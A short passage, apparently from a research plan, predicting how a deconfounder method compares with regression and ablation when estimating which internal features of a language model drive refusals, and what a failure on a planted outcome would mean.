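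The deconfounder will most likely beat plain regression in the control but lose most of that advantage on real features. Split concepts and families would probably use up many of its components, leaving a poorer estimate of harmfulness. φ within the two groups of prompts would give an early indication of whether this guess is right.

If the deconfounder did well on the planted outcome but disagreed with ablation, a violation of the independence condition would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher should then look for influences on refusal at other token positions or in e, and for features whose effects depend on one another. Failure on the planted outcome would be more decisive, because real refusals are unlikely to follow an additive equation as closely as an outcome built from one.
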